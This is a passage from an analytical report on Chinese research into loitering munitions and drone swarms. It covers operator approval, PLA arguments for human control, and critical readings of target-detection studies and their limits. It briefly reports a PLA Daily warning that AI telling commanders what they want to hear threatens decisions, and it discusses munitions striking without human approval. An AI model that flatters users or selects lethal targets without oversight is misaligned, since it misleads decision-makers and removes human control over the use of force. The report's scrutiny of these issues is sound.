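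Elsewhere in the same article, Zhang and colleagues give the operator a much larger role. Operators now have to control the flight, study the video, find targets and lock on, all at once, which Zhang and colleagues consider too much. They want software to take over the flying so that operators can spend most of their time and attention searching for and recognising targets, a role close to marking. They add that people must be able to intervene in the mission simply, safely and reliably.

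That demand could be about convenience or control. It comes at the end of a passage on workload, so "simple" probably means that the operator should have less to learn and do. But an intervention is hardly reliable unless the weapon obeys it, and in that respect the operator is a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues may expect munitions that fly themselves first, and ones that also select their targets later. They do not say whether people must still be able to intervene with the ideal munition. They also want munitions to keep some ability to carry out their task when the enemy jams the link, but do not say whether this includes striking an object that nobody has approved.

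The operator is less prominent in the other reviews. Yu and colleagues write that people and software generally share the acquisition and tracking of ships and ground targets, while software does both alone against aircraft. Aircraft move much faster and usually have a simpler background, which may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues neither praise nor criticise the human role, but they omit it when they describe individual and group intelligence. They mention civilian vehicles, along with trees, smoke and decoys, as things that make recognition harder, but do not discuss protecting those vehicles.

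| Review | What the operator does | Burden or safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Finds and recognises targets, and intervenes in most cases | Both |
| Yu and colleagues (2023) | Helps to acquire and track ground and sea targets | Neither |
| Miao and colleagues | Receives information for decisions; they do not discuss approval | Neither |
| Huang and colleagues | Gives final confirmation, in the foreign column of their table | Safeguard, as an American emphasis |

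The last row is the most striking, but Huang and colleagues were comparing what researchers in each country emphasise, so it does not prove that Chinese weapons lack final confirmation. Zhang and colleagues say that operators must intervene in most cases, which suggests that confirmation of some kind is common, but their remark covers loitering munitions worldwide and does not specify what the operators do. Together, the reviews give the impression that Chinese engineers regard better recognition as a research problem and the operator's check mostly as something for others to decide.

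### Does approval limit the size of a swarm?

The complaint about swarms has become more pressing as Chinese ambitions have grown. In September 2026, CETC said China was moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). That March, writers in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, had argued that very large swarms could win by quantity. They appealed to Lanchester's square law (McCauley, 2026, *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*), under which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. By the same law, if operators can approve targets for only half the swarm at a time, the swarm fights at a quarter of its strength.

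The law probably overestimates the loss, because it describes units that keep firing throughout a battle. A loitering munition strikes once, so a swarm of 200 never needs more than 200 approvals. The operators' workload depends largely on how many false nominations they have to reject.

Suppose three quarters of the software's nominations are correct, each takes 15 seconds to check, and operators always judge correctly. To find 200 real targets, operators must check about 267 nominations, which takes 67 minutes of work. Ten operators could finish in about seven minutes. If only a quarter of the nominations are correct, they must check 800, which takes ten operators 20 minutes. Better recognition would therefore make larger swarms possible even if a person still approved every target.

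The example leaves out some difficulties. Several munitions may nominate the same truck, the operators may tire, and an attack meant to overwhelm air defences needs all the munitions to arrive at about the same time. Operators could approve targets in advance while the munitions circle. Zhang and colleagues give the Chinese Feidao 5 an endurance of 55 minutes, so they may have enough time. But the earlier operators approve a target, the more the scene can change before impact.

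Jamming is a stronger argument against requiring operator approval than the number of munitions is, because an army can train more operators, but they cannot approve targets if no video reaches them. The army must then choose whether munitions that lose contact break off or strike without approval. Under heavy jamming, having them break off could lose most of the swarm's effect. Approving targets before the munitions reach the most heavily jammed area would help only with targets that someone can already see.

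Armies can also reduce the number of decisions by letting operators approve whole formations, so that one approval covers ten tanks. This saves time, but operators lose some control over which objects are selected.

### Chinese arguments for human decisions

Many Chinese military writers defend the human role. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarises a *PLA Daily* article by a researcher at the PLA's Naval Research Academy, who argues that people remain essential to unmanned operations and have a part in developing the technology, planning the operation and carrying it out. Their part in carrying it out matters because people who only design and plan could leave the software to choose among five trucks.

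Some of the reasons are practical. According to The Week (2025), *PLA Daily* argued on December 31, 2024 that commanders can respond to changing situations and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within limits that its algorithms set in advance. This argument applies well to image detectors, because an operator who sees people with stretchers around a truck can work out what is happening even if the training pictures included no such scene.

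The same article preferred that humans plan and AI executes. A type-and-area attack could fit this division, since a person plans the search and the munition carries it out. Another *PLA Daily* article in the 2022 report expected command systems to move towards a "human-on-the-loop" approach, which in munitions would leave the choice of target to the software. Writers can therefore sincerely defend human control while accepting that a machine picks the target.

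*PLA Daily* has long held that AI should process information and offer options, while a human commander makes the final decision. Lim (2026) searched its articles for keywords such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop" in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, published on the American website War on the Rocks. Lim cautions that the counts show how often the newspaper uses such language and do not replace a close reading of each article. Lim also suggests that the newspaper may no longer be able to maintain this position.

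Having a person make the decision does little good if the software misleads them. According to the South China Morning Post, an article in *PLA Daily* calls AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear a "severe threat" to command decisions. The warning applies more to AI advisers than to image detectors, which don't adjust their results to suit the user. But a system that shows operators only its most confident target nominations could also make them too ready to agree.

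*On the Humanitarian Regulation of Autonomous Weapons*, a Chinese law article, adds an argument about responsibility. It defends "meaningful human control", the idea that people should supervise autonomous weapons closely enough to keep their use lawful, and connects this with Kant's ideas of moral responsibility and human dignity. On this view, even a perfectly accurate detector would still need human supervision, because software cannot be held responsible for a death.

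The article admits that the idea is too vague to work well as a rule and proposes regulating different kinds of weapon to different degrees. It builds on the British roboticist Noel Sharkey's levels of control, which range from a person deliberating about each target to software attacking with no human involvement. Such a scheme could regulate a munition that searches for trucks on its own much more strictly than one that attacks only what an operator has marked. China's official distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons does not do this.

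Others leave the question open. In *自主武器如何变革未来战争*, Zhu and Long (2019), then at the National University of Defense Technology, reviewed a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. They say its central question is whether to hand life-and-death decisions to machines. They recommend the book as a useful reference but consider Scharre's position limited.

The government publicly insists on human control of all relevant weapon systems, a position that the defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, states in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang was responding to reports about American demands for unrestricted military use of AI, so he was also criticising a rival. Some outside observers doubt that Chinese research follows this position. *Machines in the Alleyways*, in which Georgetown University's research centre CSET summarises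 an article from *The Diplomat*, describes PLA-linked work on swarms for urban warfare as part of a push towards strikes with minimal human oversight.

These defences mostly concern command and responsibility in general. They give good reasons for human judgement, but do not specify how much time an operator should get to examine each truck or what a munition should do when the link fails. The engineers' complaint is about these details, so the two groups can disagree about swarms without contradicting each other on principle.

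China's military could speed up strike decisions without handing them to machines. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), writers in *PLA Daily* have argued that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command, and cited Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield information system. One remedy is to let front-line officers approve strikes without asking their superiors, but American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will allow its officers that much freedom. The party might be just as wary of software that selects targets, or it might trust software more than junior officers.

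## Recognition accuracy in Chinese laboratory tests

A munition's software must recognise a target before it can strike it autonomously or propose it to an operator. Chinese researchers have published many accuracy scores for such software. Most come from tests that draw training and test images from the same collection, so the images usually show similar ground through the same cameras. These tests avoid most of the domain shift, or difference between training images and field conditions, that lowers accuracy in use.

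The military tests described here used stored images or simulators. Some of the images came from flights, but the software analysed them afterwards.

### Finding tanks in heat images

*Improved YOLOv5 infrared tank target detection method under ground background* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2023), from Xidian University and the Xi'an Modern Control Technology Research Institute, is one of the most openly military studies. Its method is meant to help a weapon's infrared seeker find tanks on the ground. During the early search, a tank covers less than 16 by 16 pixels.

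Their dataset has 13,379 images and a single class, tank. A real seeker, apparently carried on an aircraft, recorded 6,818 of them. The team generated the other 6,561 from computer models of tanks, soil, plants, roads and buildings, and of the heat each gives off. Real images are expensive because collecting them takes many flights.

The total includes altered copies of existing images, a common way to enlarge a collection. Liang and colleagues do not give the number of originals or explain how they kept copies of one original together when they divided the collection into training and test sets. If copies of the same original ended up in both sets, the software was tested on near-duplicates of images it was trained on.

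Liang and colleagues scored the software on 2,675 images they call a validation set. Developers normally use a validation set during training to decide which version of the network to keep, then take the final score from another set. Liang and colleagues describe no other set, so their scores are probably somewhat too high. They also ran a separate test with 5,000 images taken more than five kilometres from the target, again including altered copies.

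| | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector, main collection | 84.2% | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| Modified detector, main collection | 98.8% | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| Standard detector, beyond 5 km | 84.2% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| Modified detector, beyond 5 km | 90.2% | 86.4% | 87.4% |

For every 1,000 tanks in the main collection, the modified detector finds 871 and raises about 10 false alarms, while the standard detector finds 733 and raises about 137. Beyond five kilometres, the modified detector still finds 864 of every 1,000 tanks but raises about 93 false alarms. At seven kilometres, one tank in the test covered only about 5 by 11 pixels.

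Some of the long-range figures are odd. The standard detector's precision is 84.216% in both tests, which may be a copying error. The detector also found a larger share of the distant tanks than of those in the main collection. The team retrained the detectors on long-range images, which could explain the higher share but also makes the two tests not directly comparable.

Liang and colleagues used a desktop graphics card and do not report how fast their model ran. They say that a seeker has limited computing power, and that they plan to make the model lighter and add more real images in later work. The study therefore shows that software can find most tanks in this collection, but not that it could do so inside a seeker.

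### Small gains over standard detectors

Many Chinese teams, like Liang's, modify parts of a detector from the YOLO family. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a series of civilian detectors that find and classify all the objects in an image in one pass, which makes them fast. Huang and colleagues consider such modification one of China's strengths.

PLA engineers were trying to shrink such detectors for drones several years ago. In *Lightweight Real-Time Target Detection Model for Remote Sensing Images*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) at the Air Force Engineering University simplified an already small YOLO model. Their version ran clearly faster on aerial and satellite-type images from Wuhan University, while accuracy rose by only 0.22, presumably percentage points. The extra speed is useful for a drone with a small computer, even with almost no gain in accuracy.

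*Recognition Algorithm for UAV Ground Military Targets Based on Improved Yolov5n* (王, 展 and 邹, 2024) describes a detector that takes up 3.4 megabytes, about the size of one smartphone photograph and 0.4 megabytes less than the standard Yolov5n. The researchers worked at North University of China, the Hunan Yunjian Group and an aerospace testing institute in Inner Mongolia. Their detector reached an average accuracy of 81.5%, 0.9 points higher than the standard version, and processed 113 images a second. The abstract does not name the processor, and a desktop graphics card can be many times faster than a drone's computer.

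A gain of 0.9 points could be luck. Training starts from random numbers, so the same detector trained twice gets slightly different scores. Scores also depend on which images are in the test set. In a set with 500 targets, 0.9 points would be only four or five targets.

Wang, He and Li (2025) of the Beijing Institute of Technology tested a detector on harder images in *A Lightweight Multi-Scale Context Detail Network for Efficient Target Detection*. They collected 4,616 images of tanks and soldiers, partly from footage of the war in Ukraine and partly from military simulations. Most show the targets from the air, and the set includes smoke, camouflage and half-hidden targets. The team trained the detector on 3,231 images and tested it on 924 others from the same collection, so the test does not measure accuracy on images from other sources.

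The new detector had a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 68.1%, so for every 1,000 tanks and soldiers it finds 681 and raises about 110 false alarms. The standard model, the smallest version of YOLO11, was 4.3 percentage points lower in precision and 1.6 lower in recall. The new detector found four of five tanks in one dark image and one of two in thick smoke.

Wang and colleagues also report a stricter kind of mAP, which averages the results for ten levels of overlap between the software's box and the human's, from 50% to 95%. On this measure their detector scored 40.1% and the standard model 38.2%. On VisDrone, a public collection of drone images with ten classes, the same design scored 20.1%, apparently after fresh training, and the standard model scored 19.6%. Their detector's score was therefore 20 points lower on VisDrone, a much larger difference than the gap of less than two points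 between the two models on either set of images.

The stated purpose of this work changed during publication. The April 2025 preprint is titled *A Lightweight Multi-Scale Context Detail Network for Efficient Military Target Detection* (2025). By June, the journal version had dropped the word "Military" and added a statement that the research was exclusively for humanitarian and civilian uses, such as search and rescue. The journal version also acknowledges that the technology has military uses. The classes are still tanks and soldiers, so the test still measures how well software finds military targets, and both abstracts call the detector well suited to "tactical deployment".

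### From recognising a target to deciding on an attack

In *Ground Target Detection and Damage Assessment by Patrol Missiles Based on YOLO-VGGNet* (2022), Xu, Yu and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology describe software that first looks for tanks, radars, supply vehicles and tents, then judges whether each target is intact, slightly damaged, missing a key component or destroyed. "Patrol missile" is another translation of the Chinese term for a loitering munition. A swarm needs damage assessment to avoid sending a second munition at a truck that the first has already destroyed.

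The team did all of this in Unity, a program for making video games and simulations. They had 250 images of each target type for developing and testing the damage assessment, and kept 50 of each for the test, so a single image changes the result for a type by two percentage points. The software was 16.0% more accurate than a method that compares images from before and after a strike, and 8.8% more accurate than an earlier neural-network method.

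Judging individual components, such as a radar's antenna or a tank's turret, was harder, and the software got their condition right 72% of the time. If half of the components were destroyed, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simulated vehicles were also probably easier to judge than real ones, because simulators tend to reuse a few computer models, whereas real wrecks burn, collapse and scatter in many ways.

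The team later added thermal images, and *Ground Target Recognition and Damage Assessment of Patrol Missiles* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy gains of 19% and 10.3% over the same two kinds of older method, again in simulation. Heat from an engine or fire might reveal damage that an ordinary camera misses, but a simulated test of this is only as reliable as the simulator's model of heat.

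In a third study, the software decides whether to attack. *Autonomous Attack Decision-making of Missile Swarm on Ground Targets* (徐, 颜 and colleagues, 2024), which has the same Xu as lead author, simulates a swarm of loitering munitions with no communications. Munitions at different heights have different jobs, and each carries its own recognition and damage software. During the dive, a munition checks the target again and decides whether to continue. In the simulation, the swarm completely destroyed the moving targets in its area and wasted fewer munitions.

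This is a type-and-area attack in which software also makes the final decision on whether to abort. The simulation suggests that these decision rules can work if the swarm recognises targets correctly, but a swarm that recognises simulated vehicles may still confuse real ones. The study is better evidence of what PLA researchers want to build than of what a Chinese weapon can do.

### Fast detection on small computers

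The best evidence on small computers comes from *A Generative Adversarial Network-Based Method for Intelligent Detection of Military Targets* (August 2026), by Li, Tang and Shi of Nanjing University of Science and Technology's Zijin College. They used 12,480 images of tanks, armoured vehicles, ships and military aircraft from public aerial collections and their own, with about 2,500 for testing. Precision was 91.2% and recall 88.9%. The mAP was 92.7%, 1.9 points above the best standard detector in the comparison.

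Military images are scarce, so the team enlarged the training set with artificial ones. One neural network generates pictures of targets such as tanks, and it improves by training against a second network that distinguishes generated pictures from real photographs. Adding the artificial images raised mAP from 49.8% to 66.9% with ten real labelled images per class, and from 82.7% to 91.3% with 100. A developer may therefore need fewer real photographs of a new target type than the size of these collections suggests, at least if the test images resemble the training images.

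Li and colleagues then shrank the detector and timed it on five small computer boards of the kind used in robots and drones.

| Board | Images per second | Average power | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 18.3 | 8.9 W | 91.6% |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 39.5 | 12.8 W | 91.9% |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 71.9 | 14.9 W | 92.0% |
| Jetson Orin NX | 106.4 | 22.1 W | 92.1% |
| RK3588 | 33.8 | 7.6 W | 91.4% |

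Shrinking the detector reduced its accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The system's camera takes 25 images a second, and four of the five boards are fast enough to process every image. The RK3588, which has a Chinese-designed chip, would use less than four watt-hours in half an hour, an average of less than eight watts, whereas Liang's desktop card can draw about 250 watts.

The detector needs about a thirtieth of a second per image on the RK3588. An operator who takes two seconds to look at a truck and decide takes about 60 times as long. Even with a small computer, the person is the slowest part of the process, as Zhang and colleagues complained, but the extra speed does not improve the choice of target.

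Difficult conditions reduced accuracy much more than running the detector on small boards did. Li and colleagues made separate test sets for low light, partly hidden targets, cluttered backgrounds, small targets and motion blur. mAP on these sets ranged from 78.1% for small targets, 26% of which the detector missed, to 84.7%. The team tested these conditions one at a time, but a munition could easily meet several at once, for example when looking for a distant truck under trees at dusk.

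They also trained each model five times from different random starting points, which makes a lucky result less likely. It is unclear why their "baseline" detector has exactly the same accuracy scores as a standard YOLO model elsewhere in the article but more than twice as many parameters. This makes it less certain how much each modification contributed.

Other teams estimate speed from the amount of calculation. Wang and colleagues report that their detector, which they ran on a desktop card, needs about six billion operations per image. Zhang and colleagues report that chips in recent loitering munitions perform four trillion operations a second. Such a chip could in theory process over 600 of these images a second. Real chips would be slower because they spend much of their time moving data, but the margin is large.

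Newer kinds of model have not yet replaced these small detectors. Liang and colleagues added a component based on transformers, neural networks that can relate distant parts of an image to each other, to their tank detector. Wang and colleagues compared their design with two small transformer-based detectors and scored 2.6 points higher with 15% less calculation. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, have so far had a different role. Li and colleagues cite work from 2024 that used them to create more training data for military target detection, which a large computer can do long before launch.

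Flight tests are easier to find outside this military literature. In *Real-Time Intelligent Detection Algorithm for Ship Targets*, a drone carried an RK3588 board over the sea and took 3,850 pictures. Ships appeared in 200 of them, and the software detected them correctly in 179, or 89.5%. That rate excludes any false alarms in the other 3,650 pictures, and open water is a simpler background than a village or a wood.

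*A Novel Object Detection-Based Air-to-Ground Target Search and Localization Strategy* (2026), from Beihang University and an aerospace institute in Wuhan, describes a rescue project that also ran a detector on a drone's computer. It reports an mAP of 98.58% at 18.7 images a second. The detector's classes are rescue workers, supply boxes and vehicles, and the drone is meant to hover over each in turn and wait for an operator's command. These projects are evidence that detection can run on board, but they did not test recognition of military targets on land.

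### Why researchers use same-source tests

A same-source test lets researchers change one thing at a time. If two detectors are trained and tested on the same data, a difference in their scores probably comes from the software or from chance. Li and colleagues added their modifications step by step, and mAP rose from 88.2% to 92.7%. If the scores came from two separate flights, the light, route and vehicle positions would all differ, and it would be hard to tell what had caused the change.

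The tests are also cheap and safe. A team can run thousands of images overnight, find the software's mistakes and try again, without flying anything or damaging a vehicle. Testing on a small board also measures processing speed, which depends little on what the images show. The same detector takes roughly as long to process an image of a tank in a Chinese field as one in a Ukrainian village, so Li and colleagues' speeds should carry over to new places better than their accuracy.

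If software misses 319 of every 1,000 targets in test images from the same collection as its training images, its users have little reason to expect better results in unfamiliar terrain. A high score is weaker evidence of how the software will perform in the field, because the targets in that collection may be easy to recognize.

### What the software never had to tell apart

The studies mostly use between one and five classes, nearly all of them military.

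| Study | Classes | Main score | Where the software ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Tank | AP 89.0% | Desktop computer |
| Xu and colleagues (2022) | Tank, radar, supply vehicle, tent | 72% for the condition of components | Simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | Tank, soldier | Precision 86.1%, recall 68.1% | Desktop computer |
| Sun and colleagues | Tank, battleship, fighter, helicopter, soldier | None in the abstract | Not named in the abstract |
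| Li and colleagues | Tank, armoured vehicle, ship, military aircraft | mAP 92.7% | Five small boards |

The fourth row is from the Harbin Institute of Technology and several partners. In *Toward Optical Military Targets*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an image collection for military drone reconnaissance because such images are scarce and sensitive. Its five classes look so different that a person would rarely confuse them. A tank and a fighter aircraft are much easier to tell apart than a military truck and a farmer's truck.

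None of these lists has a class for tractors, buses, ambulances or civilian trucks. A detector can still learn to ignore such vehicles as background if enough of them appear in its training images, but a test measures this only if they also appear in the test images. Liang and colleagues describe buildings, grass, desert, fields and mountains, and some scenes about as bright as the tanks, but no other vehicles. Their precision of 98.8% therefore shows that the software rarely mistakes those backgrounds for a tank, but not whether it would mistake an excavator for one.

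Adding look-alike vehicles to the test images could lower precision considerably. In the main test, the modified detector makes 871 correct detections and about 10 false ones for every 1,000 tanks. If the images also contained 1,000 tractors and the detector mistook one in ten for a tank, it would raise 100 more false alarms, and precision would fall from 98.8% to about 89%.

Wrecks are also rare in these collections. Xu and colleagues' simulated targets are an exception, and they show that a destroyed tank still looks much like an intact one. Without a separate class for wrecks or a damage check, a munition could be wasted on a tank that burned out days ago, and it could also hit people who had come to recover the bodies.

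The "soldier" class is a more serious problem because the laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A detector whose only classes are "soldier" and "tank" groups them with everyone else in uniform. An operator might notice raised hands if the picture is sharp enough. The detector may also label a hunter or a civilian in a green jacket as a soldier.

Researchers choose so few classes because pictures of military vehicles are hard to get, and every additional class needs more of them. Li and colleagues themselves list the limited range of military targets as a weakness. By contrast, public collections contain huge numbers of pictures of civilian vehicles, so a team could fairly easily measure how often its software mistakes a farm truck for a military one.

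### Why "tank" does not mean "enemy tank"

None of these studies tests whether software can tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones, because their labels identify only the type of object. In Wang and colleagues' footage from Ukraine, both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, sometimes the same model. A detector that labels them all "tank" scores as fully accurate, even if half belong to the side that launched the munition.

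A vehicle's model can sometimes indicate which side owns it. Taiwan, for example, has American-made tanks that the PLA does not use, so software that could reliably identify the model would often identify the side too. The published tests do not measure whether software can distinguish tank models, because they put every kind of tank in a single class.

Painted symbols help only at close range. If the tank that Liang and colleagues photographed at seven kilometres stood side-on, each pixel would cover about 60 centimetres, and a symbol a metre wide would span less than two pixels. The symbol might not show in a thermal image, since paint is usually about as warm as the metal beneath it.

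Armies therefore rely largely on information from outside the image, such as reports of their own units' positions or radio signals that identify friendly vehicles. 徐 and colleagues' simulated swarm has no communications. If a friendly tank entered the search area after launch, the software would correctly classify it as a tank, and nobody could call off the attack.

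## Tests on unfamiliar and battlefield images

Measuring domain shift requires training software on one kind of image and testing it on another. In *ST1.0*, published in February 2026, Wu, Lian and colleagues at the PLA Army Academy of Artillery and Air Defense in Hefei trained tank detectors on simulated images and tested them on real ones, including 1,000 from the war in Ukraine. Average precision (AP) fell from about 73% on simulated images to about 17% on the war images.

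### Three sets of simulated tanks

Images of future battles do not exist, and Wu and colleagues say that everyday reconnaissance does not supply enough pictures either. Many developers therefore train on simulated images, but few check whether the software then works on real ones. Wu and colleagues list 11 earlier military image collections, and in only two cases did anyone train software purely on simulated images and test it on real ones. One was a 2020 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Wu and colleagues describe its results on real images as close to zero.

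The team made three sets of 1,600 images, all showing tanks as a drone would see them. The first came from a simulator the laboratory built. Its users can set the drone's height and angle, the terrain, season, time of day and weather, including five densities of fog. The second set came from Arma 3, a commercial war game. For the third, the team collected pictures, mostly online, from other games, such as War Thunder and World of Tanks, and from 3D model websites.

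Wu and colleagues trained four detectors on each set, for 12 models in total. YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 belong to the fast YOLO family. Cascade R-CNN picks out promising regions of an image and then examines them in several steps, and RT-DETR is built on transformers. The team left the designs unchanged and used no techniques against domain shift because they wanted to measure the effect of the images.

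The team then needed real pictures for the test. Two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, together hold 1,847 pictures of tanks, but the team found only 41 suitable ones taken from a drone's point of view. The 1,000 war images came from search engines and military websites. People checked them by hand and kept those that looked as if a drone had taken them. The team also picked 41 representative war images to compare with the same number of public photographs.

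### From the simulator to Ukraine

| Test images | Mean AP of the 12 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, from the same set as the training images | 72.65% | 59.1% | 84.3% |
| 41 public photographs | 31.95% | 10.7% | 51.7% |
| 41 war images | 19.59% | 1.8% | 45.5% |
| 1,000 war images | 17.19% | 2.4% | 37.4% |

The score fell about 41 points from simulated images to real public photographs, and another 15 points from those to the 1,000 war images. There were only 41 public photographs, so a few unusual ones could shift the score, but the small and large sets of war images gave similar results.

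Scores on simulated images were a poor guide to which detector would do best on images from the war. YOLOv12 scored highest on all three simulated sets when the test images came from the same source as the training images. RT-DETR scored highest on the 1,000 war images whichever set it was trained on, though once by only a tenth of a point.

Detectors that score about the same on real photographs can perform very differently on war images. RT-DETR scored 40.0% on the public photographs after training on the laboratory simulator and 40.3% after training on Arma 3. On the war images, the same two models scored 6.8% and 28.5%, a fourfold difference. Wu and colleagues nevertheless recommend using results on real photographs to estimate how a detector will do in battle.

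The team later combined the simulated sets. The best result on the 1,000 war images was 42.30%, from RT-DETR trained on all three sets together. The three sets contain 4,800 images, and the team used 3,840 for training and the rest for choosing and testing the model.

### Why some simulated images worked better

The laboratory simulator, with all its weather settings, produced the least useful training images. The averages below are for all four detectors.

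| Images | Average tank size (pixels) | Tanks per image | Mean AP on 1,000 war images after training on this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory simulator | 55 × 40 | 7.1 | 4.0% |
| Arma 3 | 84 × 73 | 2.3 | 19.6% |
| Other games and web sources | 212 × 131 | 1.8 | 28.0% |
| War images, for comparison | 225 × 187 | 1.4 | – |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a detector learns little detail from very small tanks, and that one trained on crowded scenes may become biased toward them. They also found that the laboratory's images looked the least realistic. They then used neural networks to convert each image into a list of numbers describing its appearance, and plotted each list as a point. The laboratory's images lay well apart from the real ones, while those from the games lay closer.

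These explanations are plausible, but the three sets differ in size, crowding and realism, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The third set was also the most varied, since it drew on several games with different graphics, and variety may have mattered more than realism. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes TNO and FOI, reports that several studies found variety mattered more than realism for simulated training images in general.

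The team's results from combining image sets fit that view. Replacing half of the third set with Arma 3 images, while keeping the total at 1,600, raised the mean score on war images from 28.0% to 30.1%. Using both sets in full doubled the total to 3,200 images but left the mean at 30.1%. Adding the laboratory's images to the full third set lowered the mean from 28.0% to 25.3%.

The advantage of large tanks may also come from how the team chose its war images. People tend to publish clear, close pictures, and the team discarded low-quality ones. With the wide-angle camera from the earlier example, a seven-metre tank would span 225 pixels only at about 50 metres, although a zoom lens gives the same view from farther away. The war images therefore resemble the end of an approach more than the search, and the laboratory's small tanks might be more useful for distant targets than these results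 suggest.

### How low is a score of 42%?

Wu and colleagues used the stricter kind of AP, averaged over ten overlap levels from 50% to 95%. Suppose a detector finds every tank and raises no false alarms, but places each box a tenth of the tank's width to one side and a tenth of its height too low. The area shared by the predicted and correct boxes is then 68% of the total area they cover. Each box passes at four of the ten levels, so the detector would score 40%, compared with 100% on the usual measure, which requires only 50% overlap.

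Detectors trained on real pictures do not score much higher on the strict measure, even in same-source tests. The Beijing Institute of Technology's 2025 detector for tanks and soldiers reached 40.1%. Two more recent Chinese detectors, one for bad weather and one for camouflaged vehicles, reached 44.6% and 43.7% on the strict measure and 78.5% and 82.7% on the usual one. An AP of 42.3% could therefore mean the software finds most of the tanks. The comparison is rough, because the other collections have more classes and, in one case, much smaller targets.

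Wu and colleagues used the same strict measure throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the fall from 73% to 17%. It may have exaggerated the fall if domain shift mostly made the predicted boxes less exact, or if the people labelling different sets disagreed about details such as whether to include the gun barrel. Neither effect could explain much of a score as low as 2% or 4%.

The models were also handicapped by training without any real pictures of tanks, although at least one, YOLOv10, started from a network already trained on real photographs of everyday objects. An army with some real pictures would add them to the training data, as the Beijing team did with footage from Ukraine. The study is best read as an estimate of how software would perform against tanks that its developers could only simulate.

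The test was easy in other respects. As in the laboratory tests, the labels mark no civilian vehicles and do not record which army owned a tank. The team kept only pictures with tanks in them, so the scores do not measure how often the software would falsely detect a tank in empty countryside. The 42.3% score was the highest among 40 trained models, and an army preparing for a new war would not know which one to use.

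Wu and colleagues conclude that simulated images can relieve the shortage of battlefield pictures to some extent and so support the use of weapons in combat. They add that the models' ability to handle new kinds of image is still limited, and that developers will need other sources of images and techniques designed for domain shift. They admit that their simulated battle scenes were not realistic or complex enough. Elsewhere, they call the detection results from simulated training "good", but that description fits the best model much better than the average one.

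### Bad weather

*RShDet* (2026), a Beijing Institute of Technology paper on detection in haze, notes that most detectors for aerial images are developed in clear weather. In *RHG-DETR*, another team at the institute (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for what they call special targets on images degraded by blur, rain, snow, fog, strong light, darkness or electronic interference.

Their April 2026 preprint defines "special vehicles" as military and civilian vehicles built for a purpose, from tanks and radar systems to fire engines and ambulances. In the images, however, the team labelled only tanks, rocket launchers, soldiers, tank turrets and the launchers' rocket pods. The test therefore cannot show whether the software would mistake an ambulance for a rocket launcher.

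The collection has 8,546 images from the internet, with 5,982 for training and 1,710 for the final test. The weather and interference effects in the images are all computer-generated and come in mild, moderate and severe forms. Some images combine two problems, such as blur and fog.

The new detector is a modified version of RT-DETR, the design that did best on the war images from Ukraine. On the usual mAP measure, it scored 78.5%, against 74.8% for a small standard RT-DETR. For every 1,000 targets, it found 744 and raised about 105 false alarms, while the standard version found 702 and raised about 121. The journal version, published in June, reports the same score. It also reports that the detector was faster and more accurate than software that cleans up the image before looking for targets, an approach other researchers have proposed for blurred drone video.

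The 3.7 points are a gain over another detector in the same bad weather, not a measure of how much the weather reduced accuracy. The training images contained the same kinds of artificial fog and rain as the test images, so the experiment shows how well software can learn to handle weather that its developers foresaw and could imitate. Real fog comes in patches, and rain also collects on the lens.

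Wang and colleagues show five scenes in which the software failed at least partly under severe conditions, including soldiers in a trench under heavy blur and fog, and rocket launchers on a dark plateau. It had particular trouble picking out turrets and other parts. They list heavy blur, glare and extreme darkness as unsolved problems.

They also describe gains of 1.8 and 1.7 points on two public datasets, of drone pictures and street scenes, as evidence of "cross-domain generalization". But those datasets have classes such as pedestrians and traffic lights, which a detector trained on tanks cannot identify, so the team must have retrained the software on each one. The results suggest that the design is useful for other tasks, but they do not show that a trained detector keeps its accuracy on a new kind of image, which is what Wu and colleagues tested.

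### Camouflage and decoys

Paint and nets can make a vehicle look like its surroundings, and special coatings can also hide its heat, but it is harder to hide from several kinds of camera at once. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), mostly from Fuzhou University, put three kinds of camera on one drone. The first is a thermal camera. The second separates light into 25 narrow wavelength bands, mostly beyond what people can see. The third measures polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which differs between light reflected by smooth metal and by leaves.

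The team photographed five kinds of camouflaged vehicle in woods, grassland, suburbs and towns. Four of the five are metal and plastic versions of a tank and a missile vehicle, so the software also had to tell materials apart, as it would to recognise a decoy. The targets are tiny, with a metal tank covering on average about 1,200 of the five million pixels in a polarization image.

| Cameras | Precision | Recall | mAP |
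|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal only | 87.3% | 52.2% | 73.1% |
| Colour bands only | 92.3% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| Polarization only | 91.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| All three | 89.9% | 70.4% | 82.7% |

Each camera has its own detector, and the system generally accepts an object if at least two detectors agree on it. The detectors make different mistakes. In one scene the thermal camera's detector missed a metal tank, because bare metal gives off little heat radiation and reflects that of its surroundings. The detector for the camera with many colour bands produced false detections of plastic vehicles among vegetation.

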